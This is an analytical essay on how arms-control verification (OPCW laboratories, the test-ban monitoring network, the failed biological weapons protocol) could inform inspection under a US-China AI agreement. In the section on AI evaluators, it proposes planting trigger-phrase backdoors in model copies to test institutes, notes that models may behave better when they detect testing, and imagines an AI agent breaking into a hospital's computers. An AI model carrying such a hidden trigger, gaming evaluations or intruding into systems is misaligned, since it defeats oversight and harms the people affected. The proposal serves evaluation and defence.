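The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to inspect anything. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both but called the talks an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

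Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In China's official account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

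The incident channel could become a small start on verification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China could compare the hospital's logs with Washington's report. After a year of honest reports, each side would know something about the other's regulator. However, the channel would reveal little about incidents that stay inside one country.

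### Could they inspect each other?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Mutual inspection is therefore the normal choice for an agreement between two rivals, though the figures don't measure which inspectors caught more violations. The researchers favour a new inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members, but they set aside whether the United States and China would agree to one.

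The United States and China have hardly any of the four conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil. Neither has had a political change that makes its leaders want outside checks. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore fears giving away its methods, and China fears a freeze that would make the gap permanent.

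Unequal programmes also make it hard to agree on a fair number of inspections. Suppose the United States has 60 large AI data centres, China has 20, and each may visit five of the other's a year. A given Chinese site then has a 25% chance of a visit, and a given American site about 8%. To offer the same assurance, the United States would have to accept 15 visits in return for five, which would be hard to defend in Congress. An exchange of models would also be lopsided, because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can already examine them, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs secret.

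The INF Treaty is therefore a more realistic model than ABACC for a first agreement. It worked between enemies because it covered an object that was large, easy to recognise and slow to move. AI chips arriving at a data centre have some of these qualities. American and Chinese inspectors could stand at the loading docks of a few declared sites and count the racks going in and out, without seeing any models or code. This would help enforce a limit on the size of known sites. But it would not show what the chips were doing, and someone could send a finished model out over the network without the inspectors noticing.

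AI verification bodies might find staffing easier if they borrowed specialists for short missions, as ABACC does, instead of hiring them permanently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The specialists would have to come from government institutes, because an engineer on loan from a company would return to it knowing how a competitor runs its data centres.

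An even smaller first step could be for an American and a Chinese team to tour one data centre in each country, chosen by the host. Argentina and Brazil likewise exchanged presidential visits for years before anyone took a sample. A tour would prove almost nothing about compliance, since the host would pick a site where it had nothing to hide. But it would show each government which parts of a site the other insists on covering, and they could argue about those before an agreement depended on them.

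Other countries would have reason to watch such a deal closely. Argentina and Brazil satisfied each other while both resisted the Additional Protocol, and two AI superpowers could likewise agree to overlook risks that fall mainly on other countries. Without an outside body taking its own measurements, governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's would have to rely on assurances from the two countries with the most to gain from a lenient rule.

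## Shared laboratories and sensors for chemical weapons and nuclear tests

An outside body can take its own measurements without owning every laboratory or sensor. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects samples itself and sends them to laboratories in its member states. The network that detects nuclear tests relies on stations in about 90 countries and sends the raw data to any signatory of the test-ban treaty that wants it. In both regimes, governments may have to rely on evidence from a rival's facilities.

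### National offices, international inspectors, national laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Each must have a national authority, an office that collects declarations from chemical plants, sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and receives its inspectors. The inspectors work for the OPCW, not their own governments. They oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, completed in 2023, and they still visit chemical plants to check that declarations are accurate.

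When inspectors need a sample analysed elsewhere, the convention requires at least two "designated laboratories" to do it. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), 29 laboratories in 24 countries held this status in March 2026 for samples such as soil and water. There is a separate list for blood and urine. The 29 are spread unevenly over the OPCW's regional groups:

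| Regional group | Laboratories | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States, Australia and Türkiye | 14 | 13 |
| Asia | 10 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 4 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |

The network has grown since July 2019, when it had 22 laboratories in 18 countries (OPCW, 2019). It includes Chinese, Russian, Iranian and American laboratories, so no bloc has sole control of the chemical analysis.

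### How a laboratory earns and loses its status

The OPCW tests laboratories about twice a year. One laboratory prepares samples by adding chemicals to a material such as soil. Along with these samples, each participant receives a blank of similar material with nothing added and a control containing known chemicals, as Atas explains in a conference presentation. Participants have 15 days to report what they found, and a second laboratory helps the OPCW mark the reports. In the test that began in October 2025, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped mark the reports.

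That test used seven chemicals, and OPCW (2026) published every laboratory's grade. A laboratory received an A for identifying all seven with good enough data, a B for six, a C for four or five, and a D for fewer. Twelve of the 25 regular participants got an A. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not support any of them well enough for others to check its answers.

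A laboratory that reports a single false positive in an OPCW test gets an F. In a 2025 test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that the preparers had not added, according to OPCW (2025). It got an F, a worse grade than laboratories that missed most of the chemicals. The rule is harsh, but a false report of a nerve agent could help start a war. The OPCW announced a designated laboratory in Africa in July 2024, but its March 2026 list includes no African laboratories.

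To earn designation, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. After a poor result, the OPCW can suspend the laboratory or withdraw its status. In both cases, it stops sending the laboratory real samples. A laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before taking another test. Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026. Only four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had fallen short on their last three grades.

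Requiring three good results in a row separates good laboratories from mediocre ones much better than a single test would. Suppose a laboratory has a 99% chance of identifying each of seven chemicals and never reports a false positive. On each test, it has a 93% chance of an A and a 6.6% chance of a B, so it meets the three-test standard 98% of the time. If the chance per chemical were 90%, the laboratory would get at least a B in 85% of tests but would meet the standard only 36% of the time.

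The tests also show whether laboratories tend to miss the same chemicals. In the test that Algeria failed, the 16 laboratories that reported results missed about a fifth of the chemicals on average. If their misses had been independent, two laboratories would both have missed a given chemical about 4% of the time. But at least 11 of the 16 missed one chemical, so two laboratories picked at random would both have missed it at least 46% of the time. More than half of the 16 were not designated laboratories, and a designated pair would probably do better.

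### A sample from Salisbury

The OPCW used this system after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Scientists at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, identified a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

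OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) and the director-general's later statements describe how the samples travelled:

1. An OPCW team collected blood from the three patients after checking their identity against official photographs. It also took samples from places that might still be contaminated.
2. The team obtained portions of samples that British officials had already taken, so that it could check the British analysis as well.
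3. It kept the samples under a documented chain of custody and brought them to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Seals and signed records let a later reader see who held a sample at each moment.
4. The OPCW sent samples to four designated laboratories, along with controls whose contents it knew.
5. The laboratories reported to the OPCW, which compared their results with each other and with the British findings.

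Two laboratories analysed the blood samples and two analysed the environmental samples, according to *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a post on The Trench, an arms control researcher's blog. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and said it was very pure. The public summary named neither the chemical nor a culprit, but member states could read the chemical's name in a classified report.

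Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different chemical, the incapacitating agent BZ, along with its precursors. He said Britain and the United States had possessed BZ and the Soviet Union had not. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he asked why the OPCW had left BZ out of its report.

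The OPCW replied on 18 April in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). Ahmet Üzümcü said that the OPCW had put a BZ precursor, known as 3Q, into the control sample, and that two laboratories had found and reported it. He said the 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, in which the laboratories had found no other chemical. If this account is right, Lavrov's evidence showed that the laboratories were working properly. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical.

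The technical explanation is convincing, but governments had to take part of it on trust because the OPCW withholds the laboratories' full reports to protect the laboratories' identities. The Spiez laboratory could not defend itself because its contract forbade it to confirm or deny any role. There are good reasons for this secrecy. The day after the summary came out, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers preparing to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked nearby.

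A digital fingerprint could make such a dispute easier to settle without giving up the secrecy. Before sending out the controls, the OPCW would write a note of their contents, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the text, and give every member the note's fingerprint. Had it done this, the OPCW could have published the note when Lavrov made his claim. Anyone could then have checked the note against the fingerprint to confirm that the OPCW had not invented the 3Q explanation afterwards.

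Russia also objected that Porton Down had made the original identification. But the OPCW took its own samples and its result did not depend on the British analysis, so this objection is largely answered. Chemical analysis could show what had poisoned the Skripals but not who had done it. After the same chemical poisoned two more people near Salisbury that summer, killing one of them, OPCW (2018) again identified the substance, reported that a sample was 97–98% pure, and left the criminal case to Britain.

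### Syria: what happened and who did it

In Syria, the main dispute came to be over the gap between identifying a chemical and naming an attacker. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, but the mission had no mandate to say who had. After an attack on the town of Khan Sheikhun in April 2017, four designated laboratories found that victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance. Üzümcü called the results "incontrovertible", according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Director-General Shares Incontrovertible Laboratory Results Concluding Exposure to Sarin* (2017). A blood test can show exposure to sarin, but investigators need other evidence, such as flight records, bomb fragments and witnesses, to work out who dropped it.

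In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including the one on Khan Sheikhun, and Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, complained that they had not visited the town and had relied on samples collected by others. It vetoed extensions of the investigation three times in October and November 2017, and the mandate expired. Any permanent member of the Council can likewise veto an investigation that might embarrass an ally.

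Üzümcü then asked for the OPCW to have the power to name attackers itself. IDSA's *CBW News* (2018) reports that Britain gathered the support of 64 member states for a special session. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW this power, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In its first four reports, the team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in three places and Islamic State for an attack in a fourth. The OPCW published a fifth report in January 2026, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016.

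Russia and Syria argued that the members had in effect amended the treaty by an ordinary vote, and that only the Security Council could assign blame. The team's supporters replied that the convention already requires the OPCW to ensure compliance, which is hard to do without knowing who broke the rules. The supporters' reading seems better, but a two-thirds vote cannot make the losing side accept the team's findings.

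The evidence also drew objections. Syria refused to let the team in, so investigators relied heavily on interviews, videos, satellite images and samples that others had collected. Two former inspectors disputed the fact-finding mission's report on a 2018 attack in Douma. An OPCW inquiry said the two inspectors had not seen all the later evidence. Lack of access weakens a finding, but if it always invalidated the finding, a government could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

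OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the OPCW's actions did not cause his government's fall. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists the OPCW's 157th report on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons under October 2026, 13 years after Syria joined the convention.

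An AI federation would face the same separation if an agent broke into a hospital's computers. Logs might show that an AI agent did it and which files it copied, but the hospital would need records from a cloud company or developer to learn whose agent it was. Before any incident, while none of them knows whose company will be involved, members should decide who may request those records and who may name the responsible party.

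### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Wasil and colleagues note that any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, which cannot refuse it. The inspectors may arrive at the border with only 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so. No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

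In its annual reports, the United States has accused several members of breaking the convention. Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection despite such suspicions, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but the rules and the politics suggest some likely ones.

An inspection that misses a hidden stockpile could help the accused country. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a neighbour has a stockpile at a site, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it if it were there, which makes the overall chance of a find 35%. A clean result should lower the government's estimate only from 70% to 54%, but the neighbour would present it as proof of innocence. An inspected country can also delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the border, during which it could remove a small stockpile, and it can cover equipment and papers that it says are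 unrelated.

A request also reveals something about the accuser's spies, since the accuser has to state what it suspects and where. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own. Governments have found it easier to ask for clarification, invite OPCW experts to their own territory, as Britain did, or publish intelligence. Each year that passes without a request makes the first one look more hostile.

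The unused power may still deter some violations, though nobody can measure how many. An AI federation's secretariat could keep such a power in use by picking a few sites at random each year for the same kind of inspection. It could add requested inspections to the same schedule without naming the accuser. An inspection would then no longer be a public accusation, and inspectors would get practice before an emergency.

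### Listening for nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on sensors that run all the time, so nobody has to make an accusation to start collecting evidence. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities, of which more than 300 are in place:

| Facility | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | Waves through the ground |
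| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half of them, radioactive gas |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

Host countries run most of the stations. Station equipment digitally signs the data so that later tampering can be detected, then sends the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there combine signals from different stations into a list of events, and analysts correct the list. The centre sends the raw data and its analysis to national data centres in the signatory countries.

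Analysts need several stations to locate an event. The event sends out a fast wave and a slower one at the same time, and the gap between their arrivals at a station grows with distance. If the waves travel at 8 and 4.6 km per second, a gap of 60 seconds means that the event was about 650 km away. Circles drawn around three stations, each with a radius equal to that station's distance from the event, cross near the source. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, analysts then look at the event's depth and compare the strength of waves that travel through the Earth with that of waves that travel along its surface. Surface waves tend to be stronger in an earthquake than in an explosion of similar size.

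The organisation may filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. Suppose the Vienna centre lists an event under a mountain in country A. Country B's scientists can run the raw signals through their own software and decide that it was an explosion, while country C's decide from the same signals that it was an earthquake. A country with few seismologists can use the centre's analysis instead, and so depends on it more than a large country does.

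North Korea has provided the main real test of the network, with six announced explosions:

| Date | Approximate magnitude | Radioactive gas linked to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | In Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | In Japan, 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | No firm link |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | No firm link |
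| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | No firm link |

The seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In 2006, when the network was far from complete, 22 stations recorded an explosion that was probably smaller than one kiloton. In 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded the test. The results from gas detection are much weaker, even though radioactive xenon gas is the proof that an explosion was nuclear. A well-sealed tunnel can keep the gas in, and hospitals and reactors release some of the same xenon.

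These results show that the network works well for tests at a known site by a government that announces them. They are weaker evidence that it would detect a very small test that a country wanted to hide. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably carried out such tests, which Russia denied. The alleged explosions were too small for the network to confirm or rule out.

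### A network whose treaty is not in force

The test-ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories nevertheless set up a preparatory commission in 1996 to build the network, and it has been operating the stations provisionally. Members together pay somewhat more than $100 million a year and receive data that also help with tsunami warnings and earthquake research.

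The commission cannot send inspectors. Once the treaty is in force, inspecting a suspicious site will require 30 votes on a council of 51 states. Under the chemical weapons rule, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it. A country accused of a nuclear test would therefore need far fewer council members on its side to prevent an inspection than one accused of breaking the chemical weapons ban.

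Host countries can also stop sending data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary, a fair claim while the treaty was not in force. But other governments noticed the gap at once and became more suspicious.

AI institutes could likewise start sharing evidence before governments agree on a treaty. Detection would be much harder for them, though, because a model gives off no signal when a developer finishes training it, whereas foreign stations picked up seismic waves from North Korea's nuclear tests without its permission.

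### What AI evaluators could copy

AI institutes have run joint tests of models, but nobody has tested the institutes blind. An organiser could train several copies of an openly available model, planting a fault in some of them, such as ignoring safety rules whenever a certain phrase appears. Each institute would have 15 days to identify the faulty copies and supply records supporting its answer. A different country would prepare the models each time, and the organiser would publish the grades and require institutes to explain their errors.

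The organiser would have to decide how severely to punish false alarms. Giving a laboratory an F for one false positive makes sense for chemical weapons, but a false alarm about AI might only delay a release by a few weeks while others repeat the test. A missed danger could be much worse. If an institute lost its status over one false alarm, its staff would learn to keep doubtful findings to themselves.

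Planted faults are also a less realistic test than planted chemicals. One of the OPCW's test chemicals is thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down, and a purchased molecule of it is identical to one from a battlefield. A fault that researchers deliberately put into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. An institute that passes such tests has shown that it can find known kinds of fault.

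OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) says that the OPCW also grades laboratories during real work, on control samples it sends with the real ones, and that satisfactory work can count as an A in the next test. An institute could similarly test a developer's new model alongside two that the organiser already understands, with all three unlabelled and accessed through the same interface. Disguising them would be difficult because models often have recognisable styles.

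Unlike a chemical sample, which shrinks with every split, a model can be copied perfectly for almost nothing. But a stolen copy would give a thief the developer's whole product, whereas a few millilitres of contaminated water would be of little use. Two institutes should therefore test one protected copy in a secure data centre, using the digital fingerprint to confirm that both tested the same version.

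Comparing their results would then require statistics. Two competent laboratories should both find sarin in a contaminated sample, but two institutes testing the same AI model may get different results, because a model may answer differently each time and may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose one institute gets a dangerous answer in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 42 of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 13. With 1,000 attempts each, the same percentages would almost certainly mean that the institutes had done something differently. Chemical laboratories can also check their measurements against the OPCW's shared database, while AI evaluators have no agreed reference for what a dangerous capability looks like.

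Institutes could share the raw records of their tests, as the test-ban stations share their signals. The testing software would sign each record as it was made and send it to all members, except that any instructions for making weapons or attacking computers would stay in the secure data centre. Everyone could see if an institute failed to send its records. Each government would make the final judgement itself, which would probably make the arrangement acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. But no country would have promised to accept another's findings, so the arrangement would give a federation the evidence it needs but not mutual recognition.

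The secure data centre should also store a sealed copy of each model version it tests until the time for challenging the result has passed. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspected country may keep part of every sample and have it analysed again if it doubts the result. An AI developer may update its model every few weeks, so the tested version may no longer be on sale by the time a second institute starts work.

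## The biological weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 member states but no inspectors or laboratories, so nobody can take a sample under it and send it to laboratories in several countries, as chemical weapons inspectors can. Governments agreed on the ban in 1972, spent most of the 1990s trying to add verification, and gave up in 2001. The case is discouraging for AI because a germ culture, like an AI model, is easy to hide and copy.

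### A ban on purposes

The convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons for delivering them. It doesn't list forbidden germs or set maximum amounts, so it covers germs that nobody had made in 1972. But whether a germ is legal can depend on its purpose, which inspectors cannot measure. The same flask of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme.

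Inspectors would also learn little from equipment, because vaccine makers and weapons makers both grow microbes in tanks, concentrate them and test them on animals. An inspection may therefore be inconclusive, as the current affairs website openDemocracy points out. The convention also allows defensive research, which armies often keep secret.

A biological weapons programme can be very small. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that a few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in one room. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could take over an ordinary factory and grow the agent within days from a starter culture. In September 2001 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon had tested part of this idea by building a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and using it to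 grow a harmless relative of anthrax.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but had no right to send inspectors. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that tainted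 meat does not easily explain.

Other governments therefore waited 13 years for an answer that a prompt investigation might have given them in weeks. The Soviet programme was enormous and still stayed largely hidden, so small size is not the only reason biological weapons programmes are hard to detect.

### Visits that stopped at the military's gate

The defector's account led to an experiment in inspection. In January 1991, a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories and test chambers, claiming that these rooms were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, a member of the technical staff said that the site was working on smallpox, but senior officials then denied it.

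In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to much better terms. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Western teams went to Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by Pfizer. One Pfizer plant, in Indiana, stood on the site of an American germ weapons factory from the Second World War, which gave the Russian visitors a reason to be suspicious too.

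Visits to military sites were supposed to come next, but the three governments never agreed on rules for them. The arrangement had lapsed by the mid-1990s, and no foreign inspector has entered Russia's main military biology laboratories. The earlier visits gave Western governments a much better picture of Biopreparat, but they excluded the military sites, where suspicion was greatest. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would have the same gap.

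### The plan for a protocol

Members had meanwhile begun to discuss inspections for everyone. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations because it thought an international body could not verify the ban, but it accepted a study by government scientists, known as VEREX. The scientists assessed 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that no single one would be enough but that some combinations could help. Ward, deputy head of the American delegation in the later talks, calls these results vague and inconclusive.

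The Clinton administration shared the doubts about verification but thought that more openness could still deter violations. In 1994 members agreed to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, and about 55 of them took part in the talks from 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of 218 pages. It would have created an organisation with powers that the convention lacks. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compare the two:

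| Task | Convention alone | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring important sites | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Checking declarations | Nothing | Visits to sites chosen at random |
| Clearing up a doubtful declaration | Nothing | Written questions, a meeting, then a visit |
| Looking into a suspicious site | Consultations, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | An investigation on site |
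| Looking into an alleged attack | A UN investigation, if the country concerned invites one | An investigation in the field |

Pearson and colleagues, who supported the protocol, expected about 2,500 sites worldwide to make declarations and 90 of them (3.6%) to receive a random visit each year. At that rate, a given site would have had a 31% chance of at least one visit in ten years.

Suppose a government hid weapons work at one of these sites and visitors had a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance of discovery would be about 1% a year, or 10% over ten years. If the government used an undeclared site, random visits would never reveal it. Another country would have to request an investigation, and Pearson and colleagues expected investigations to be extremely rare.

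### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text or any amended version of it. He gave his reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley argued mainly that the protocol would detect very little. He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could be relevant, and that the number kept changing. In his view, the chemical treaty works better because making the ingredients of chemical weapons requires recognisable plants, and only a limited number of them exist. Visits under the protocol would also go mostly to countries with large biotechnology industries rather than to the most likely violators. According to the American analysis, even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have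 given useful and complete information.

He also thought that visits would expose secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it works so efficiently. The United States had the largest declared biological defence programme, so it had the most military information to lose. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records another American objection, that violators could gain political cover by claiming to comply with the protocol.

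Pearson and colleagues answered the statement point by point. Surveys by other governments had found far fewer sites to declare: 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy, and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. But the surveys covered only the most relevant sites, while Mahley counted every site a violator could use. A short list makes inspection affordable, but it also lets a violator see which sites to avoid.

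Mahley's critics argue more convincingly that he compared the protocol with perfect verification, when the real alternative was almost no verification. They also show that the United States had asked for short-notice inspections in 1994 and supported declarations, visits and investigations in 1998. It had persuaded the other negotiating countries to require less of smaller defence laboratories, then complained that the declarations would be incomplete. But none of this answers the objection that violators could use the protocol as political cover.

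Critics of the American position had some practical evidence about commercial secrets. In the 1990s Britain held practice inspections at government and commercial sites, and Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant. These trials suggested that inspectors could learn a good deal from records, equipment and interviews while the hosts protected their secrets. Because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons to hide, the trials are much better evidence that inspections can protect secrets than that they can detect hidden weapons.

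Iraq provides the best evidence on detection. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq. Iraq told them a plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and found it had bought about 39 tonnes. They could not account for about 17 tonnes, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. Accounting for supplies exposed the programme, but it took four years and inspection powers that no government would accept unless it had lost a war.

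### Would the talks have succeeded anyway?

Ward argues that the United States took the blame for a negotiation that was already failing. The talks ran by consensus, and several countries made demands that others could not accept. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to replace national export controls with rules that would have made it hard to refuse a sale. Russia wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which could have settled the Sverdlovsk case. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds.

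Pearson and colleagues point out that more than 50 of the states in the talks had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. But this did not oblige anyone to accept the text unchanged, and a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan had asked in May to go back to an earlier draft. Ward had represented the government that walked out, so he had a reason to blame others as well, but the demands he lists were real. An agreement in 2001 would probably have been hard to reach even with American support.

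### What members have instead

Since 1987 members have been asked to fill in yearly forms about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Only about half did so in the early 2020s, up from about a third in the mid-2000s. A small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, collects the forms, but nobody checks the answers. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022) dates the office to 2007. It began with three staff and gained a fourth post after 2022, while the chemical weapons organisation employs about 500 people.

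Accusations of violating the convention go to governments. In 2022 Russia became the first member state to ask the Security Council for an investigation under the convention, claiming that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the council's other ten members abstained. The vote reflected alliances more than what was happening in the laboratories, and no independent inspectorate existed to examine the claim.

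In December 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. Its mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations (2026). The group works by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification.

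By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But some delegations had refused in the full meeting to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and nothing binds anyone until all members accept the whole report. The group had not yet adopted any recommendations, and its mandate allowed only one more session, on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode if that session failed.

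Even if adopted, the draft would create a body for scientific advice, one for international cooperation, and another working group to discuss verification, but no inspectors. The convention still has some value without them. CBW Events gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. But nobody knows how many governments would have wanted such weapons without the ban, or how many have them in secret.

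### How much of this applies to AI?

Judging AI by its purpose raises the same problem. A model that finds faults in software can help a company repair them or help an army attack, so a ban on models "for attack" would leave inspectors guessing at motives. Numerical limits are easier to check, and in the protocol talks Russia proposed amounts of each germ below which a laboratory would count as innocent. Ward objected that this would create "safe harbors" for weapons work. A compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could likewise protect a developer that trained a dangerous model with 9×10²⁵ FLOP.

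The chemical treaty has a sensible way around this. It uses quantity thresholds to decide which sites must make declarations, but bans chemical weapons in any amount. An AI agreement could likewise use its compute limit to decide who must admit inspectors, while still forbidding certain dangerous capabilities in models below the limit.

The need to protect trade secrets also hinders inspection in both fields. Some drug companies depend on a specially bred microbe, and anyone who steals a few living cells can grow more. AI developers have a similar worry about theft of their models' weights. AI inspectors may have an advantage if they can use a secure data centre that releases only the agreed result. A biological inspector could carry a kit that shows only whether anthrax is present, but a positive result would prove little at a laboratory that makes anthrax vaccine.

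The most important difference is the size and number of sites. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips from very few manufacturers, while suitable biological equipment is sold almost everywhere. If the protocol's 90 yearly visits went to 50 large data centres instead of 2,500 biological sites, each would receive nearly two visits a year instead of one every 28 years. Mahley's complaint about visiting the wrong countries would also be much weaker, since the countries with the most large data centres are those whose frontier training worries other governments.

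This advantage largely disappears once training ends. Someone with a copy of the finished model can run it on a few chips, much as someone with a starter culture can grow a germ in one room. The argument that nobody can verify a ban on such technology is therefore too broad for large training runs, but nearly right for the use of small or stolen models. The American objection of 2001 would rightly apply to an agreement that promised to verify both.

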